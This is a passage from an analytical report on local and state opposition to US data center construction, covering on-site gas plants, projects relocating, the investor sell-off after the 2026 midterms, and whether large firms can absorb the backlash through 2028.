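On-site power plants also affect people who live near a data center, since their turbines run day and night. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. In Memphis, xAI ran turbines before it had air permits for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 at the site in 2025, and the county health department approved 15 that July.

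On-site plants could benefit PJM customers, because a data center that never draws on the grid doesn't add to demand in the capacity auction. But the neighbors would get the exhaust and noise. Customers might also save less than it seems, because a developer that buys turbines for its own plant competes for them with companies that would build plants for everyone else.

### Where projects go instead

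Developers have changed where and how they build, but opposition is seldom the only reason. The table separates changes that have happened from plans.

| Change | What has happened | How far opposition explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Another local jurisdiction | Developers have continued on nearby land after a refusal | Clearly, in individual cases |
| Industrial or unincorporated land | Developers use it because it needs fewer approvals | Partly, since existing buildings also save time |
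| On-site gas plants | Companies have built some and applied for many more | Little, since the main reason is the wait for the grid |
| Other countries | Companies are building large campuses abroad | Unclear, since most have other reasons |
| Orbit | Companies have announced tests and applied for permits | Little so far |

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water but could use more electricity. Opponents got a different design, but the project continued and the council lost its influence over it.

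Microsoft's experience in Wisconsin is harder to classify. The company dropped a site in the village of Caledonia in October 2025 after residents objected. In January 2026, neighboring Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved 15 more Microsoft data centers. The company might have wanted those buildings anyway, so nobody can say how much of the Caledonia project moved there. If the project did move, total computing power hardly changed.

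Texas was the obvious choice for companies that wanted quick approvals. Barkin and her co-authors expect it to host close to 30% of the capacity the United States adds in 2028. Sites under construction there include the 1,820 MW Stargate Frontier campus and Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400 MW site meant mostly for Anthropic, according to Stanciuc. Developers that chose Texas to avoid a fight in Virginia or Ohio now face a governor-elect who has promised a pause.

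Companies have also announced large campuses abroad, including one in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners unveiled in May 2025. Its backers wanted cheap energy and Gulf money, and they planned it before most American moratoria existed. The project therefore isn't evidence that local opposition drove data centers overseas, though a company with sites in several countries has more choices when an American county rejects a data center.

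Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors to oppose them. Google said in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked federal regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These plans can't replace a data center campus that a community has refused any time soon, and SpaceX is still expanding on the ground in Texas.

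Some of the most visible changes are in how companies treat nearby residents. Amazon and Google have started to give up nondisclosure agreements, according to Barkin and her co-authors. Dropping them addresses one of residents' most common complaints, but it could also shorten the head start that companies gained from secrecy.

Microsoft has spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, which it leases back to the city for $10 a year. Knuhtsen and his co-authors present such spending as part of how experienced developers win approval. They say a good developer arrives at the public hearing having already heard every objection and prepared an answer. Residents may reasonably see this as a better-organized sales campaign, even though it provides them with a water plant.

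### How investors reacted to the midterms

Investors took the November 2026 elections as bad news for data center construction. On November 4, the day after the vote, shares of the power company Vistra fell 14% and those of the equipment maker Vertiv fell 13%, while some of the biggest technology companies rose (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The next day, shares of almost every large AI company fell. The S&P 500 closed down 4.4% (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or $2.3 trillion in market value.

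Smaller companies' shares fell more than larger ones', which fits fears of a construction slowdown. During trading on November 5, Reuters reported drops of 12% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and more than 14% at the data center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN. Amazon fell 2.5%, and Alphabet and Microsoft about 2% each. A large company can wait for a permit or use another site, but a small one that has borrowed to build a single campus may not be able to. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record that day.

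Vistra's fall is especially relevant to PJM, where the company owns many power plants. Vistra earns more when capacity is scarce, so investors who expected fewer data centers had reason to value it less. Fewer data centers would, however, help PJM's customers.

But the sell-off can't show how much construction the opposition will stop. Investors were already worried about interest rates and whether AI spending would pay off. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen by roughly half or more since October 6, before most of November's votes were cast. Weak earnings at some technology companies and falling Asian markets added to the losses on November 5. The elections may have prompted investors to sell shares they already thought were too expensive.

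About 40% of planned US data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, according to data from the firm Cleanview cited in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45% is in states likely to restrict data centers, Stanciuc reports. Both figures count everything planned in a state, including projects that already have their permits and projects that would never have opened anyway.

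### A growing brake, or a cost that large firms can absorb?

The main evidence that large firms can absorb the backlash is that they keep expanding. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft signed binding contracts for 10 GW of capacity in 2026, after earlier cutting back on new leases. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* also forecasts rapid growth despite increasing obstacles. Local governments were adopting restrictions at a record rate in the six months to June 2026, but SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of how much capacity the largest companies would build for themselves by year-end by only about 1% over that period.

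Creative Strategies estimates that buildings and power systems account for only about a third of what the largest companies spend on AI infrastructure, with the rest going to chips and other equipment. If local conditions raised the cost of buildings and power systems by 10%, the total would rise by about 3.4%.

Power costs are even smaller compared with potential revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that a megawatt of AI computing could bring in as much as $100 million a year. The highest average price in PJM's original backstop plan, $555 per megawatt-day, comes to about $200,000 per megawatt a year. Even if the revenue estimate is ten times too high, new capacity would cost only about 2% of revenue. A year's delay would cost the company that year's entire revenue, which explains why developers accept expensive conditions but fight pauses.

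Barkin and her co-authors make the same distinction. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and then go ahead, but spending more doesn't help if the state has stopped issuing a permit the project needs. They calculated that 30 GW planned for 2028 would be exposed if candidates who wanted a pause won in every state where they ran, compared with 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidates won. Texas accounts for more than half of the larger figure, and the candidate who wanted a pause won there.

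The argument that opposition is increasingly slowing data center construction depends much more on state governments than on county boards. A developer refused by one town can try the next, but has fewer places to go if several large states pause construction at once. In 12 states, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. Ohio is the most important of these states for PJM, and its incoming governor campaigned on stopping or pausing construction.

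Timing also supports this argument. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so restrictions adopted in 2026 would mostly affect buildings due in 2028 or later. SemiAnalysis's reassuring figures for 2026 and 2027 mainly describe projects that had their land, permits and equipment before the backlash peaked, so they can't show that later projects will proceed as easily.

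But campaign promises are weak evidence of what governors will do. New governors may settle for conditions when they weigh the lost investment, and legislatures or courts may limit their orders. A pause can also end quickly, as it did in Texas, which resumed issuing environmental permits in November. That gave developers about two months to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office.

The evidence strongly suggests that large firms can absorb the backlash through 2027. The outcome for 2028 depends on a few decisions that states, above all Texas, have yet to make. A pause in Texas through the end of the spring legislative session would come when many projects due in 2028 need permits. If Texas and Ohio instead only impose conditions on projects, most of the 30 GW could still go ahead, and the chip shortage might matter more than a lack of towns willing to host data centers.
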